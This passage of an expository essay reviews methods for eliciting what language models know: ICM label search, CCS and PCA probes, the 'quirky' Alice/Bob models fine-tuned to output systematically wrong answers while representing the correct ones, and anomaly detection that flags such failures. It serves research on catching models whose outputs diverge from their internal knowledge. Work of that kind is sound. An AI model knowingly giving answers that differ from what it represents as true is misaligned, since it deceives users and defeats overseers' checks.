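Richer consistency conditions might exclude more rival features than negation does. EleutherAI's VINC-S method, for instance, adds invariance to the PCA approach, so that a probe should give the same answer when a question is paraphrased. That could exclude a feature such as the opening word of a question, but not a character's opinion, which stays the same however the question is phrased.

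*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* goes much further with internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which dispenses with probes and searches for a whole set of labels that fit together. The score of a labelled dataset D is

U(D) = α·Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

Here P is the probability that the language model assigns to label yᵢ for example xᵢ, given the other examples and their labels. The sum measures what Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same maths problem as correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

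The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T gradually decreases. Because it accepts some lower scores, the search can recover from early mistakes. The final labels then serve as training data for the model.

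Two pairs of opposite claims from the paper illustrate the score: that lying is more harmless than honesty, or the reverse, and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, or the reverse. Logic requires only that one claim in each pair be true and the other false. Favouring honesty and cheating meets this requirement, but a model given the honesty labels would not predict the cheating labels. Favouring lying and cheating is more coherent, but it conflicts with the model's concept of "harmless". ICM can therefore usually determine from the task's wording which label means true, whereas CCS needs truth-disambiguation.

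The results are much stronger than those of CCS. Accuracies in the table are in per cent. The ICM and reference columns are for fine-tuned Llama 3 models, and the CCS column is for the best probe from any layer.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
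| Better assistant response (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human labels) |
| Gender of a blog's author | not reported | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct labels) |

On Alpaca, the human training labels came from one annotator per example, while the test answers came from a majority of four, so ICM's advantage may owe more to noise in the training labels than to surpassing human judgement. The blog task, which was to predict a blogger's gender, is the closest of the four to what people want from unsupervised elicitation, because human annotators were right only 60% of the time. If ICM had found what people would guess, it should have scored about 60%, but it scored 80%. However, a model has little reason to represent people's guesses about bloggers' gender, so those guesses were probably a weak distractor.

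Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of ICM to train a reward model without human labels. A reward model scores an assistant's responses during training. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with this reward model matched one trained on production-grade human labels on average, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. In an earlier version of the experiment, with the smaller Haiku 3.5, they had reported that the unsupervised assistant outperformed its human-supervised counterpart. But when they tested the reward models themselves, the Sonnet version trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM.

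### The poem about the sun

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to the critics' point that many features satisfy logical consistency. It is a partial answer, since arbitrary labels such as coin tosses would not predict one another. But a clean distractor would pass the test easily. Suppose that a model, given enough examples, assigns each label 99% probability when the labels follow Alice's opinion and 80% when they are correct. Over 100 examples, the log probabilities add up to about −1 for Alice's opinion and −22 for truth. The CCS loss can be the same for both, but mutual predictability gives Alice's opinion the higher score.

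The search does not always find such labels. In the test with poems, Wen and colleagues generated pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun and counted that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, which they had expected because the method depends on salience.

The result is also mildly reassuring about stray words. Labels based on the word "sun" would have been highly predictable from one another, yet the search did not settle on them. Its starting point and the wording of the task seem to have kept it near the model's ordinary idea of a good poem. They would protect much less against a professor's opinion of a maths solution, because that opinion bears directly on the question.

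Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM on their datasets with salient features, because it produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. On LIAR, its labels followed political leaning. Both methods build on labels that the model finds plausible given other labels, so ICM might well fail there too.

Logical consistency contributed less to ICM than its name suggests. Removing it made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, though on Alpaca the search then nearly always gave every example the same label. Consistency thus rules out degenerate solutions, much as CCS's confidence term rules out answering 0.5 to everything, while most of ICM's performance comes from the model's existing concept of the task.

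### Models trained to answer wrongly

Comparing methods with and without labels requires a model that represents the correct answer internally but outputs a different one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Their set-up, which has a truthful "Alice" and an erring "Bob", covers twelve datasets and eight base models. EleutherAI later used it to test its own variations on CCS.

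Bob's errors follow rules that resemble plausible mistakes. On addition problems, he accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. In film and product reviews, he calls a text positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words. A probe that follows Bob therefore makes systematic errors, but reversing its answers would not generally recover the truth, unlike with the misleading prefix of 2022.

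In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and applied them to the hardest quarter in Bob's. They measured the share of the gap between Bob's performance and Alice's that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC of probe − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53)

A probe trained to give Bob's answers averages 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts averages 0.87.

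| Method | Labels used in training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single texts | Alice's easy questions | 68% |
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| CCS | None, Alice's easy questions only | 54% |
| PCA | None, Alice's easy questions only | 54% |
| CCS | None, all questions | 15% |
| PCA | None, all questions | 36% |

The last two rows are the most damaging for the unsupervised approach. Its main attraction is that it can train on questions nobody can label, but doing so made both methods much worse. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". A likely reason is that the full data contain a strong alternative to truth, which is what the named character would answer. The two match in Alice's contexts but often differ in Bob's, so they don't conflict when the training data include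 only Alice's questions.

When trained on Alice's easy questions, CCS and PCA rarely switched to Bob's answers in his contexts, and their accuracy on the training questions predicted their accuracy on the new ones well. Supervised probes were less predictable, and those that read later layers sometimes followed the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a supervised method that ignores the speaker, as CCS and PCA tend to do.

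Prompt wording affected the unlabelled methods more. On Mistral-7B, the share that CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero when a varied mixture of prompt templates replaced a single one, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every template with the same question about factual correctness raised the CCS share to 52% but lowered the supervised result to 65%.

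Mallen and colleagues recorded the probes' outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions and measured how far new cases departed from that pattern. With supervised probes, this distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94, without any examples of Bob's behaviour. The method doesn't give the right answer, but it could warn a user of a failure that might otherwise go unnoticed.

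### Contrast pairs with labels

Shah, one of the critics, told Marks that he liked linear probes and contrast pairs but would basically always use them with labels, because he saw no great reason to expect unsupervised methods to work better. Results from the quirky models support using both contrast pairs and labels. Contrast pairs raised the supervised result from 68% to 75%, and labels raised the contrast-pair result well above that of CCS.

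An early reader of Burns's proposal had argued more generally that adding whatever labels exist can only make success more likely. Unsupervised methods mostly work when the model represents truth in a simple way, and a supervised probe biased toward simple solutions should then find it too. On this view, the unsupervised result is mainly useful as a check, because a method that needs labels to perform well may have learned something from them that will not carry over. Burns basically agreed that such checks are valuable, but he remained hopeful that enough unsupervised conditions could single out truth, and doubted that human oversight would help much with this.

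His doubt concerns the most important questions. Nobody can label whether the diamond is still in the vault if the camera is the only evidence. CCS had appealed to the critics because it doesn't require anyone to write down what a model knows, which people easily confuse with what they know or what they think the model knows. The critics added that supervision is probably feasible in many less extreme cases and is a good place to start.

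Probes trained on easy labels sometimes generalize surprisingly well. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only to compare numbers, yet on sequences of computer commands it ranked safe sequences above malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, though only 0.67 on the 8B model. But the same kind of probe tracked political leaning on LIAR. Other researchers have since tried to replace the simple probe. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes methods that train a decoder to interpret activations, while its own method trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows. A more capable decoder or persona may extract more information, but its developers still have to decide what counts as a correct report when they cannot check the answer themselves.
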